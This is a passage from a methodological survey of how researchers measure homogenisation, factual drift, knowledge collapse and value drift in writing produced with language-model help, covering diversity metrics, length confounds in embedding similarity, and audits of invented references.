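Homogenisation means that texts by different authors become more alike, so measuring how varied each text is on its own can miss it. Suppose ten columnists all use a wide vocabulary but make the same argument in the same order. Each column would count as varied even though the ten are similar to each other. Columns can also be repetitive individually but differ from each other, for example when each columnist repeats a different favourite phrase.

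Texts can become more alike in one respect and stay different in others. Students might use the same words to defend different ideas, or express the same idea in different words. Researchers therefore need separate measures of vocabulary, syntax (sentence structure), style and ideas.

| Measure | What it covers | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| MTLD | Vocabulary | Words within one text |
| Shared phrases | Wording | Different texts |
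| Compression of grammatical labels | Syntax | All the texts joined together |
| Mean pairwise cosine similarity | Ideas or style, depending on the embedding | Different texts |
| Vendi score | Ideas or style, depending on the embedding | Different texts |

### Measures of vocabulary, phrasing and syntax

The measure of textual lexical diversity (MTLD) largely avoids the type-token ratio's dependence on text length. A program reads the text and keeps a running type-token ratio. When the ratio drops to 0.72, the program counts one stretch and starts again from the next word. MTLD is the number of words divided by the number of stretches, so a 1,500-word text with 15 stretches scores 100. The program then repeats this backwards from the end of the text and averages the two scores. A higher score means a more varied vocabulary.

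Shared phrases show whether different authors use the same wording. A common measure is the percentage of distinct four-word phrases that occur in at least two texts. This percentage rises with the number of texts because each extra text is another chance of a match. The two samples being compared therefore need the same number of texts of the same length.

To compare syntax, a program can replace each word with a label for its part of speech, so that "the cat sat" becomes "article, noun, verb", and then compress the labels. Compression software stores repeated sequences only once, so a collection that reuses the same sentence patterns shrinks more. In *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, Shaib and colleagues (2024) tested this and other measures on news summaries written by people and by six language models. Compressing the labels revealed the most differences between the human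 and model summaries. The labels for GPT-4's summaries, which averaged 55 words, shrank by a factor of 5.46, compared with 5.33 for human summaries, which averaged 52 words. But the labels for the original articles, which were also written by people and averaged 452 words, shrank by a factor of 5.54. Shaib and colleagues warn that scores for texts of different lengths are not meaningfully comparable.

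### Measures that use embeddings

To compare ideas, researchers usually turn each text into an embedding and calculate the cosine for every pair of texts. It is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The average over all pairs is the mean pairwise cosine similarity:

H = [1 / (n(n − 1))] Σ xᵢ · xⱼ, summed over all i ≠ j

Here n is the number of texts and xᵢ is the embedding of text i, scaled to length 1. If three texts form pairs with cosines of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, H is 0.4. A rise in H suggests that the texts have become more alike.

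The Vendi score, from Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, converts the similarities into an effective number of different texts:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

To calculate it, a researcher puts the similarities in a square table with one row and one column per text, then divides every entry by n. The λᵢ are the table's eigenvalues, which add up to 1 and show how the variation divides among independent directions. Four identical texts score 1, and four with nothing in common score 4. Two pairs of duplicates, with nothing in common between the pairs, have eigenvalues of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, so they score 2.

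Average dissimilarity is less sensitive to changes in diversity when a collection is already diverse. Suppose a large collection consists of equal groups of texts, identical within each group and unrelated between groups. Going from two groups to four and then to eight doubles the Vendi score each time, but raises the average dissimilarity from 0.5 to 0.75 and then only to about 0.88.

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 diversity measures on collections of 10,000 items. They varied the number of groups in each collection, how evenly the items were spread over the groups, and how different the groups were from one another. Newspapers would lose diversity in these three ways if they dropped some topics, concentrated on a few, or covered more closely related ones. Average pairwise distance, the most widely used measure, did worse than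 several alternatives on all three tests. Graph entropy, which first links the embeddings into a network, did best overall.

### Experiments in which models made writers more alike

Experiments rule out many other explanations for a difference between texts because the researcher decides which ones are written with a model's help. For *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to each write an eight-sentence story. They randomly offered each writer no help, one story idea from GPT-4, or up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing who had been offered help.

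The raters judged the stories from the five-idea group 8.1 per cent more novel than the unaided ones, and most of the benefit went to writers who had scored low on a creativity test. Within each assisted group, though, the stories resembled one another more than the unaided stories did. On a scale from 0 to 100, similarity rose by 0.87 points with one idea and 0.72 with up to five. These changes are small, but the unaided stories' scores spanned only 8.1 points, so the increases equal 10.7 and 8.9 per cent of that range.

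Homogenisation also depends on the kind of model. For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023), 38 experienced writers produced 300 essays on ten questions. Each wrote some essays alone, some with GPT-3, and some with InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. Padmakumar and He had another model summarise the essays as key points, and measured how much the wording of the summaries overlapped on a scale from 0 to 1. The average overlap was 0.1536 for essays written alone, 0.1578 with GPT-3 and 0.1660 with InstructGPT. Only the increase with InstructGPT was statistically significant.

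Both models supplied about a third of the text, so the amount of help can't explain the difference. InstructGPT's contributions were less varied than GPT-3's, while the parts people typed themselves were no more alike than before. The variety of single words hardly changed, but repeats rose from 0.9 per cent of all five-word phrases in the solo essays to 2.3 per cent with InstructGPT. A study of vocabulary alone would therefore have missed most of the effect.

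*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports a study of 60 Indian and 58 American writers. Each wrote about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and composed an email asking for leave. Some saw short suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed, often pizza for the food and Christmas for the festival. The average cosine similarity between the embeddings of Indian and American essays was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. A classifier that predicted the writer's country from an essay's embedding was right 90.6 per cent of the time for essays written without suggestions and 83.5 per cent for those written with them.

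For the emails, which gave writers little reason to mention their culture, accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 per cent, so the models had affected more than the choice of foods and festivals. The type-token ratio of the Indian essays rose to about the American level, which means that each Indian essay had a more varied vocabulary even though the two groups had become harder to tell apart.

The statistical tests in Agarwal and colleagues' study overstate the certainty of these results. The test of similarity between the two countries' essays treats 6,960 pairs as independent, although they come from only 118 people and every essay appears in many pairs. The effect is still in the same direction as in the other two experiments.

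The instructions people give a model can also determine whether texts converge. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini rewrite 1,375 student essays under three prompts and GPT-5 score several features of each version from 1 to 5. How well the paragraphs fitted together became much more uniform under every prompt, with 68 to 78 per cent less variance. After a simple request to improve the essay, the average score on this feature rose from 2.09 to 4.07 for the weakest third and from 3.49 to 4.12 for the strongest third.

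Variance in depth of argument fell by about half when the prompt asked for a general improvement or a free rewrite, but rose by 89 per cent when it asked for a stronger argument with counterarguments. The same model can therefore make the same essays more or less alike in one respect, depending on the request. The students took no part in the rewriting and a model did all the scoring, so the study is better evidence of how models edit than of how students think.

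### Mixed evidence from published text

Outside the laboratory, the evidence is less consistent. Dolezal and colleagues calculated the mean pairwise cosine similarity for each of their monthly samples of new websites and compared it with the estimated AI share. The two rose together, with a correlation of 0.47 (p = 0.004). Sites that the detector classed as AI-generated or AI-assisted had an average similarity of 0.0701, a third higher than the 0.0526 for other sites. But the AI share grew over time, so anything else that changed over the same three years could produce a similar correlation. Dolezal and colleagues also didn't adjust the similarity for text length.

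The study found no significant increase in stylistic similarity (correlation 0.24, p = 0.17). With only 33 months of data, the 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.5, so the style of new sites could have converged as much as their content.

It is also unclear what this test measured. The paper's results section describes the cosine between embeddings of writing style, but its methods section describes comparing character trigrams, which are sequences of three characters such as "del", "elv" and "lve" in "delve". According to the methods section, Dolezal and colleagues took each pair of sites and divided the number of trigrams that occurred in both by the number that occurred in either. If so, the score reflects spelling and subject as well as style, because two pages about mortgages share the trigrams in "mortgage" however differently they are written. The lack of a significant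 result is weak evidence that web style has stayed diverse.

A much longer record comes from CHI, the leading conference on how people use computers. In *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) analysed all 14,262 papers they could obtain from 1982 to 2026. They calculated MTLD, a measure of vocabulary diversity, on the first 1,500 words of each paper so that differences in length would not distort it. The median rose by 18.9 per cent between 2021–2023 and 2024–2026, a bigger change than between any earlier pair of neighbouring three-year periods. Variation in sentence length stayed the same. They conclude that writing at CHI did not become homogenised.

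MTLD can't support that conclusion by itself, because it measures variety within a paper, and every author could have adopted the same larger vocabulary. The study's most direct test of homogenisation is the percentage of four-word phrases that appear in at least two papers. It stayed between 0.37 and 0.41 per cent from 2009 to 2020, rose to between 0.42 and 0.45 per cent from 2021 to 2025, and returned to 0.39 per cent in 2026. This is at most a modest convergence, and it started with papers submitted in September 2020, two years before ChatGPT.

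Other changes at CHI also began before the models were widely available. The estimated break in the trend is 2021 for the share of long words and 2022 for average word length. The study's yearly figures are still consistent with a large effect from the models. Median MTLD was 93.6 in 2020, 91.8 in 2023 and 128.9 in 2026, so the whole increase came after 2023. Average word length also rose mostly after 2023, from 5.4 characters to 5.8. However, the conference nearly tripled in size between 2022 and 2026 and shifted strongly towards research on AI. Both changes could also have widened its vocabulary.

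Some convergence elsewhere also predates ChatGPT, such as the fading traces of authors' native languages in research papers.

### When a similarity score measures length

Some reports of homogenisation in online discussion may reflect changes in how much people write. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) re-examines an earlier study, by one of its authors, of 6.06 million comments from two Reddit forums, one for questions to conservatives and one for questions to liberals. After December 2022, similarity among the conservatives' comments rose 0.0081 above its projected trend, while the liberals' comments changed much less. This looked like homogenisation in one political camp.

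The earlier study embedded each comment by averaging its token vectors from DeBERTa, a language model not trained to compare sentences. With this method, all embeddings point in roughly the same direction, and random pairs of comments have an average cosine similarity of 0.924. Longer comments lie even closer to the shared direction, probably because averaging over more tokens smooths out more of what is particular to each comment.

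Liu and Shu demonstrated the effect by cutting 20,000 long comments to different lengths. The mean cosine was 0.904 when they kept the first ten words of each comment and 0.968 when they kept the first 150. That difference of 0.064 is about eight times the supposed break, although the comments' authors and topics stayed the same.

The conservatives' comments shrank from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, then stayed at about that length. Their similarity score fell while the comments were shrinking and levelled off when they stopped. The trend projected from the earlier years kept falling, so the steady scores after 2022 looked like a rise by comparison.

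### The length-only placebo

To find out how much of the result came from length, Liu and Shu built an artificial series that kept the lengths and discarded everything else:

1. They took a random sample of 915,225 comments and sorted them into narrow bins by number of words.
2. For each political group and month, they replaced every comment with a random one from the same bin. The replacement could come from any group, author or month.
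3. They recalculated the mean pairwise cosine for each group and month, then repeated the full analysis.
4. They did this 50 times and averaged the results.
5. They divided the average placebo effect by the effect in the real comments.

In the real sample, the conservatives' score rose by 0.0089 more than the liberals' after December 2022. In the placebo, it rose by 0.0072 more, or 81 per cent as much. The placebo's random replacements could not reflect an effect of ChatGPT on conservatives, yet 58 per cent of the placebo runs gave a statistically significant result. When Liu and Shu removed the part of the real series that the placebo predicted, the remaining difference was not significant (p = 0.48).

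The same problem appeared on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, where length had changed in the opposite direction. After ChatGPT's release, the average answer grew from 103 to 109 words on Super User and from 95 to 110 on Unix & Linux. DeBERTa similarity jumped on both sites, by about 1.6 times its usual monthly variation. The placebo jumped more, by 1.9 and 2.1 times its usual monthly variation.

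Liu and Shu then reviewed 31 studies that had used embeddings to look for homogenisation. They rated 6 of the 12 studies that followed text over time as at risk of this error, compared with 4 of the other 19. As far as they could verify, none of the 12 had adjusted the similarity itself for length.

### Correcting for length without losing a real effect

Researchers can correct for length by comparing only texts of similar length. Liu and Shu divided the comments into five bands, with boundaries at 15, 28, 47 and 86 words. They calculated the similarity within each band for every group and month, then averaged the five results with equal weight.

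Suppose short comments have a mean cosine similarity of 0.88 with one another, long comments have 0.97, and a short and a long comment have 0.92. If half the comments are long, the overall average is 0.25 × 0.88 + 0.25 × 0.97 + 0.5 × 0.92, or about 0.92. If 80 per cent are long, the average rises to about 0.95. The simple average of the short-comment and long-comment means is 0.925 in both cases, because similarity within each group has not changed.

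In the Reddit data, this correction reduced the difference between the two camps from 3.96 to 1.09 times the usual monthly variation, and the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.26). The corrected difference was even smaller with two other embedding models, both trained to compare sentences.

Centring, another common remedy, can make the measurement worse. The researcher subtracts the collection's average embedding from each text's embedding to remove the direction they share, then usually rescales the results to length 1. Liu and Shu tried this on the stories from Doshi and Hauser's experiment. Before centring, the assisted stories were more alike under all three embedding models, which confirms the published finding. After centring and rescaling, they appeared less alike under all three.

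The rescaling is at fault. Assisted stories tend to be close to the overall average, so subtracting that average leaves little of their embeddings. Suppose two assisted stories are left with (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1), and two unaided ones with (0.6, 0) and (0.5, 0.3). The assisted pair is 0.14 apart and the unaided pair 0.32. After rescaling, the assisted pair has a cosine of 0 and the unaided pair 0.86, so the pair that was closer now looks more different. The squared distance from each story to the average of the others in its group needs no rescaling, and it recovered the original effect.

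### How experiments and field data can both be right

Experiments compare people who do the same task with help from the same model. Published text mixes assisted and unaided writing, so averaging similarity over all pairs of texts dilutes the effect. If 35 per cent of websites are AI-generated or AI-assisted, only 0.35², or about 12 per cent, of pairs consist of two such sites. Suppose those pairs have the similarity of 0.0701 that Dolezal and colleagues reported, and all other pairs have 0.0526. The overall average is then 0.12 × 0.0701 + 0.88 × 0.0526, or about 0.0547. This is only 4 per cent higher than it would be without the AI sites, even though pairs of AI sites are 33 per cent more similar than other pairs.

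People outside experiments use different models, give them different instructions and edit the output. The subjects of published texts also vary far more than those of essays on a set question, so a change in the news or in who publishes can easily hide a small convergence. The studies often measure different things too, so a wider vocabulary in each CHI paper is compatible with the repeated phrases that Padmakumar and He found across essays.

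The experiments are good evidence that help from the same model can make different writers' work on the same task more alike. The field studies do not yet establish how much this has narrowed published writing as a whole.

### Checks to run before reporting homogenisation

- **Name the kind of variety.** State whether it is within texts or between authors, and whether it concerns vocabulary, syntax, style or ideas.
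- **Match the samples.** Use the same number of texts per period, cut to the same length. Kosch and colleagues at first let the number of papers per year fall from 31 to 9, which created a false decline in shared phrases.
- **Read the most common shared phrases.** In an early version of the CHI analysis, many came from a copyright notice that appeared in 20 of the 25 papers drawn for 2020 but in only 6 per cent of all papers from 2019.
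- **Limit the influence of prolific authors.** Among the Reddit conservatives, less than a third of an early fall in corrected similarity came from unrelated comments becoming less alike. The rest came from busy threads and frequent posters making up less of the sample.
- **Report the similarity of random pairs.** If it is already above 0.9, the score has little room to reflect meaning. Use several embedding models trained to compare sentences.
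- **Run the length-only placebo.** Publish its result next to the main estimate, and repeat the analysis within length bands.
- **Compare centred and uncentred results.** If they point in opposite directions, find out why before choosing one.
- **Separate a shared subject from a shared voice.** The largest jump in similarity in the liberal Reddit forum came in the week of 7 October 2023, when Hamas attacked Israel and many people were discussing the same event.
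- **Change the start of the baseline.** When Liu and Shu began it in 2021 instead of 2019, none of their measures showed a significant difference between the two camps.
- **Test the analysis on data with no effect.** In Liu and Shu's simulations with constant text length, 10 to 15 per cent of runs gave a p-value below 0.05, two to three times as many as there should have been.

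## Measuring factual drift

Text can become less accurate without becoming less varied, so factual drift has to be measured separately. Claims are harder to compare than words because a disagreement between old and new text has three possible explanations. The world may have changed, writers may have corrected an old error, or a new error may have spread.

If texts from 2019 and 2026 give different populations for Lagos, both may be right, because the population changes. A move away from the baseline can also be an improvement. Many writers credit Isaac Newton with the line about standing on the shoulders of giants, but *Did you cite your sources?* (Cohen and Yagel, 2026) points out that he was echoing the medieval philosopher Bernard of Chartres. If more texts mention Bernard now than in the baseline, they have become more accurate.

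An old corpus records what people believed, which was often wrong. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* reports that 243 of 608 animal studies of one kind of stroke were problematic, all of them published between 2008 and 2023. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports that journals have retracted more than 55,000 papers, over 10,000 of them in 2023. A baseline frozen in November 2022 still contains papers that journals retracted later. Those papers belong in the baseline, labeled as retracted, but agreement with the baseline doesn't show that a newer text is accurate.

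### A procedure for claims with fixed answers

A researcher can rule out most changes in the world as a cause of drift by using only claims whose truth is fixed, such as the date of a past event, the wording of a quotation, the author of a book or the value of a physical constant. Even some of these claims need care. For example, the number of planets in the solar system fell from nine to eight in 2006 because astronomers changed the definition of a planet.

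1. Choose the claims before reading the new text, and find the right answer to each in a primary source, such as the original letter for a quotation. Include obscure facts, since models make more mistakes about them.
2. Search both samples for the subject and not the answer. A search for "Sydney Harbour Bridge 1932" would miss every text that gives the wrong year.
3. Record the answer in each text. If a model does this, use the same model and instructions for both samples, and check some of its work by hand.
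4. Check every disagreement against the primary source, and class it as a change in the world, a corrected error or a new error. Keep a separate group for cases that the sources can't settle.
5. Search dated archives for the earliest appearance of each new error.
6. Count word-for-word copies separately, because one mistake in a wire report can appear in 50 newspapers.

Sorting the errors into old and new matters because the total shows only the net change. Suppose 40 of 1,000 baseline answers are wrong, compared with 52 of 1,000 later ones, a net increase of 12. If only 15 of the 52 repeat mistakes found in the baseline, old errors have fallen from 40 to 15 and 37 new ones have appeared.

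### Tracing "vegetative electron microscopy"

The nonsense phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" had appeared in 22 papers by April 2025, but dated papers show that it did not originate with language models. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) reports it in Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019, before OpenAI released GPT-3. The phrase was probably a mistake for "scanning electron microscopy", a standard technique, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

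The phrase may also have an older source, a 1959 article printed in two columns. "Vegetative" appears in one column beside "electron microscopy" in the other, and software that read straight across the page would join them. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* attributes this explanation to Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates fraudulent papers, and presents it as speculation. Snoswell's team treat it as established. Neither account shows whether models learned the phrase from the scanned article or from the mistranslation.

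The team gave several models snippets of the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently supplied the nonsense phrase, while GPT-2 and BERT did not, and the error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The team thinks Common Crawl is the most likely source. Comparing the models gives only a rough date for when the phrase entered them, since GPT-2 and BERT were also much smaller than GPT-3 and were trained on different text.

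Models may plausibly have then put the phrase into new papers, but the evidence is circumstantial. Most of the articles Magazinov found had authors from Iran, so repeated mistranslation or copying could explain many of them. A chemist flagged one paper in November 2022, too early for ChatGPT to have written it. An increase in the phrase's use among authors who don't know Farsi would be better evidence of the models' influence. Anyone counting the phrase now has to exclude articles about the error.

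The case also shows why step 4 calls for primary sources. Elsevier at first defended the phrase as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although the paper was about bacterial cellulose. Elsevier later issued a correction.

### Invented references before and after 2022

Invented references are the clearest evidence of factual drift so far, because a cited paper either exists or does not. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked up the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some real references never match a database entry, because software misreads the title or the database has gaps. The study therefore used the unmatched rate from before language models as a baseline and counted only the excess, much as Kobak's team did for words.

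The rate of references with no match in databases was stable until late 2022 and rose fastest from mid-2024. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 146,932 invented references appeared in papers in four archives in 2025. Some of the additional unmatched references could be real, since papers from 2025 cite more new work, which databases may not have indexed yet. The increase was larger in arXiv subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of model use (correlation 0.44), but those subfields may also cite the newest work.

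Checking by hand avoids this problem. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026) started with 113,588 references from computing-education papers published since 2021. Software narrowed these to 464 suspicious ones, and the team searched for each. Most were real works with ordinary errors, but 30 contained invented details. Of those 30, 17 had a real title with false authors, which Zhao's title search would miss.

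In *Fabricated citations*, Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026) audited biomedical papers from January 2023 onwards, so they have no figure from before ChatGPT. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 papers with hallucinated citations at three language technology conferences. Denny's team gives the yearly breakdown.

| Papers checked | Earlier result | Latest result |
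|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Rate before language models, set to zero | 0.39% of references, August 2025 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | As above | 0.21% |
| SSRN (social science, law and humanities) | As above | 1.91% |
| PubMed Central (biomedicine) | As above | 0.27% |
| PubMed Central, only references with a PubMed identifier | One paper in 2,828, 2023 | One paper in 277, early 2026 |
| Computing education | None found, 2021–2024 | 30 references in 14 papers, 2025 to April 2026 |
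| Language-technology conferences | 20 papers, 2024 | 275 papers, 2025 |

The two estimates for biomedicine differ by a factor of about 27. Papers in Zhao's PubMed Central sample have about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27 per cent means about 1,390 invented references per 10,000 papers. Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 per 10,000 papers in late 2025, probably because they checked only references with a PubMed identifier, which a non-existent paper usually lacks. The size of the increase is therefore uncertain, although the increase itself is well established.

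The cause of any single invented reference is also uncertain. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) notes that fraudulent paper mills and deliberate manipulation could account for some. But ordinary carelessness, which also existed before 2022, does not explain why the number of invented references has grown so quickly.

### False alarms in reference checks

A faulty checking program can produce an alarming result by itself. In January 2026, a preprint reported that 17 per cent of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models could not be traced to a source. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) withdrew that finding in November. The original program had read the references from PDF files, and it joined identifiers to the words after them and mistook fragments of tables for citations.

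İlter repeated the audit using the papers' source files. This time, 13 of 9,012 references were invented, or 0.14 per cent (95 per cent interval 0.08 to 0.25). None of the 13 was among the 939 citations that the first version had flagged.

Other automatic tools also raise many false alarms. Badalova and Mayr tested five tools on 104 references, 33 of them problematic. RefChecker caught 32 of those but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound references. At that false-alarm rate, a tool would flag about 5,000 real works in a collection of 10,000 references with 14 invented ones. Researchers should therefore also run any such tool on papers from before 2022 and check a sample of the flagged references by hand.

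Once invented references are in print, later authors can copy them. Zhao's team traced unmatched references from bioRxiv preprints to the published versions and found that 85.3 per cent were still there. The team also found a growing number of non-existent works in Google Scholar, listed only because other papers cite them. İlter suggests using invented references to trace copying, because their combinations of title and authors are distinctive. Two authors could still get the same false reference from the same model, so a match alone does not prove that one copied the other.

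### What a null result on web accuracy can exclude

Dolezal and colleagues ran the broadest test of factual claims beyond references, using their monthly samples of new websites. GPT-4o-mini extracted up to five claims from each site, and 50 paid annotators searched for evidence on the claims. The share of claims that the annotators marked as refuted had no significant correlation with the AI share (−0.19, p = 0.27).

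The paper doesn't report how many claims the annotators checked, but each annotator judged claims from five sites, which gives at most 50 × 5 × 5 = 1,250 judgements. About 20 per cent of the assignments overlapped, to measure agreement between annotators, so there were roughly 1,000 different claims at most, or about 30 for each of the 33 months.

A monthly rate based on thirty claims is very noisy. If 4 per cent of claims are false, months will average 1.2 false claims, and 29 per cent of months will have none. The standard error is √(0.04 × 0.96 / 30), or 3.6 percentage points, which is almost as large as the rate.

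With 33 months of data, the 95 per cent interval for the correlation runs from about −0.50 to 0.16. The range of a steadily rising quantity is √12 times its standard deviation. If the AI share rose steadily and the monthly error rates had a standard deviation of 3.6 points, a correlation of 0.16 would therefore mean that the error rate rose by 0.16 × 3.6 × √12, or about 2 points. The result is thus consistent with a rise in the error rate from 4 to 6 per cent.

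If 35 per cent of sites were AI-generated or AI-assisted by then, and other sites had an error rate of 4 per cent, a rise to 6 per cent overall would imply an error rate of about 10 per cent on the AI sites (0.65 × 4 + 0.35 × 10 = 6.1). The study is therefore some evidence against a large increase in false claims, but it does not rule out that AI sites make them two and a half times as often as other sites.

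Even that limit is too tight, because claims from the same site tend to be right or wrong together. The error count also leaves out some invented claims. If a small company says it won an award and an annotator finds no trace of it, the annotator will probably choose "not enough evidence", which the study did not count as an error.

### How many claims a better test needs

Suppose 4 per cent of claims on human-written sites are false, compared with 7.4 per cent on AI sites. When AI sites reach 35 per cent of the total, the overall error rate will be 0.65 × 4 + 0.35 × 7.4, or about 5.2 per cent. A researcher who wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting this rise, at the usual 0.05 threshold, needs this many claims from each period:

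n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

With p₁ = 0.04 and p₂ = 0.052, the required sample is 7.84 × (0.0384 + 0.0493) / 0.012², or about 4,800 claims per period. The total of 9,600 is nearly ten times as many as Dolezal's design allowed. The annotators took 41 minutes on average for up to 25 claims, so 9,600 claims would take at least 260 hours.

The formula assumes that claims are independent. If a researcher takes five claims from each site and errors within a site have a correlation of 0.2, the number of claims needed rises by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, to about 8,600 per period. Taking one claim per site avoids the increase.

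A small team could instead compare AI sites with human-written ones. With 500 claims from each, it would have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing an error rate of 4 per cent from one of 8.2 per cent. This would be a much more efficient way to test whether AI sites are less accurate, but it would not measure drift over time.

### Knowledge collapse

Readers can lose information even when every claim in a collection is true, if writers repeat a few facts and stop mentioning the rest. Peterson (2025) called this knowledge collapse and defined it as a progressive narrowing of the "set of information available to humans" (quoted in Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026, *Narrowing the Horizon*). It differs from model collapse in that it concerns what people can find rather than what models learn.

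In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measured the variety of claims in the output of 27 language models. They gave the models 200 prompts on each of 155 topics, split the answers into 70 million claims, and grouped claims with the same meaning. They then calculated the Hill–Shannon diversity, which applies the Vendi score's formula to each group's share of the claims. If one of four distinct claims makes up 97 per cent of the total and the others 1 per cent each, the score is 1.18, compared with 4 if all were equally common. Because rare claims take longer to turn up, the team reduced the samples until each covered about the same proportion of its source's claims.

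Diversity had generally increased in models released over the previous three years, which is evidence against a steady collapse. But every system produced less varied claims than the top 40 Google results for the same topic. Letting models consult web pages increased the diversity of their claims, while larger models tended to produce less diverse claims than smaller ones. The search results date from January 2026, so some of those pages may be machine-written. Archived pages from before November 2022 would be a better human baseline.

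A diversity score doesn't show which claims have gone missing. Peter and colleagues sorted models' suggestions for tackling climate change into 48 topics and estimated how the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot changed each topic's frequency. They used the raw models as their baseline, which isolates the effect of that training but doesn't represent human writing. Researchers could apply the same method to articles from 2019 and 2026 to find which solutions writers no longer mention.

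Such a study should include all the later articles, not just those that a detector flags. *RAG Collapse* (2026) describes a writer who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes the article personally. The article's wording is human even though the model chose the films. Writers who all relied on Google's top results could cause a similar narrowing, though each article would cost more to produce.

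There is no good evidence yet that knowledge has collapsed across a whole society. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) reviews signs that people share less knowledge in public, and warns that some of that knowledge may only have moved elsewhere. If programmers ask a chatbot instead of a public forum, the forum's archive will contain fewer answers even if the programmers know as much as before.

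## Measuring drift in expressed values

A text shows the position its author expressed, which may not be what the author believes. Columnists write for an audience, employees follow company policy, and many people now publish opinions that a model worded for them. If fewer articles condemn tax avoidance in 2026 than in 2019, the values expressed in articles have drifted, but showing that anyone has become more tolerant of it requires other evidence.

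AI assistance can change the views a text appears to express even when its writer approves every word. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another version of each paragraph, which the writer could edit. Writers edited the model's version only 23 per cent of the time and preferred it to their own in 63 per cent of cases. But readers who did not know which version they were reading judged the writers of the AI versions to be more extreme by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale, more confident by 7.8 and more optimistic by 9.6. The people and proposals were the same, so a study of the paragraphs alone would find value drift even if nobody had changed their mind.

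### Moral word lists

The simplest tool is a list of words that people use to express moral concerns. *Evolution of the Moral Lexicon* describes the best-known one, the Moral Foundations Dictionary. The dictionary follows a psychological theory that divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. "Compassion" and "brutality" both belong to care, one as a virtue and the other as a vice. The dictionary's second version has about 210 words for each category, compared with about 32 in the first.

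*Twentieth century morality* (Wheeler, McGrath and Haslam, 2019) tracked 304 moral words in Google Books from 1900 to 2007. Words about harm and care became much more common after 1980, and words about group loyalty became more common throughout the century. Words about purity declined until about 1980 and then recovered. The changing mix of books in the collection could account for some of these shifts, but a study that finds more care words after 2022 still has to show that the increase is faster than the earlier trend.

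A word list doesn't distinguish texts that support a value from texts that oppose it, so "Compassion is wasted on criminals" counts as care language. The list is also a poor guide to belief. *MFTCXplain* (2025) cites research that compared people's moral vocabulary with their answers to a questionnaire on moral concerns and found that the strength of the relationship varied by category.

Words can also become more positive or negative. "Woke" changed from a term of approval to a common insult within about a decade. *Inducing Domain-Specific Sentiment Lexicons from Unlabeled Corpora* (2016) builds a separate list of positive and negative words for each period. It starts with a few words whose sentiment has stayed stable for 150 years, then infers the sentiment of other words from text written in that period.

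### Associations between words

Word embeddings can reveal attitudes that authors never state. Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, measured how closely American texts associated occupations and adjectives with women or men:

bias = average of (‖w − m‖ − ‖w − f‖)

Here w is the embedding of an occupation or adjective, and m and f are the average embeddings of words for men and for women. If "nurse" is at a distance of 1.1 from m and 0.9 from f, its bias is 0.2. A positive score means the word is more closely associated with women. Both distances come from the same period's embeddings, so the method needs no rotation.

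The team checked the scores against outside evidence. In embeddings trained on Google News, the scores accounted for 46 per cent of the variation in women's share of each occupation, measured on a logarithmic scale. In the Corpus of Historical American English, a score of −0.05 corresponded to a workforce about 12 per cent female, whichever decade the text came from. The scores for adjectives also correlated with people's ratings from 1977 and 1990. The adjectives most associated with women included "charming", "placid" and "delicate" in 1910, and "maternal", "caring" and "emotional" in 1990.

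The close match with the census makes the scores harder to interpret. If more women become surgeons and newspapers report on them, the association can change without any change in writers' attitudes. The team therefore tested whether the scores were better explained by the actual share of women in each job or by people's ratings of how stereotypically male or female the job was. When the analysis included both, only the ratings had a significant effect. This suggests that the scores reflect stereotypes more than employment, at least in recent text.

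### Labelling positions, and why a frozen tool is not enough

People or a language model can measure positions directly by labelling each text as for a proposition, against it, both or neither. Human labelling is slow, so researchers increasingly use a model. They need to use the same version throughout, as with any other software in the comparison, so that an update does not look like drift. A downloaded model is safer than one that a company can alter or withdraw.

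A frozen tool can still make different errors in different periods. Suppose 40 per cent of columns support a policy in both 2019 and 2026. The tool recognises 90 per cent of the supportive columns in both years. In 2019 it wrongly labels 10 per cent of the others as supportive, but by 2026 models have made many critical columns more polite, and it mislabels 20 per cent. The measured support is then:

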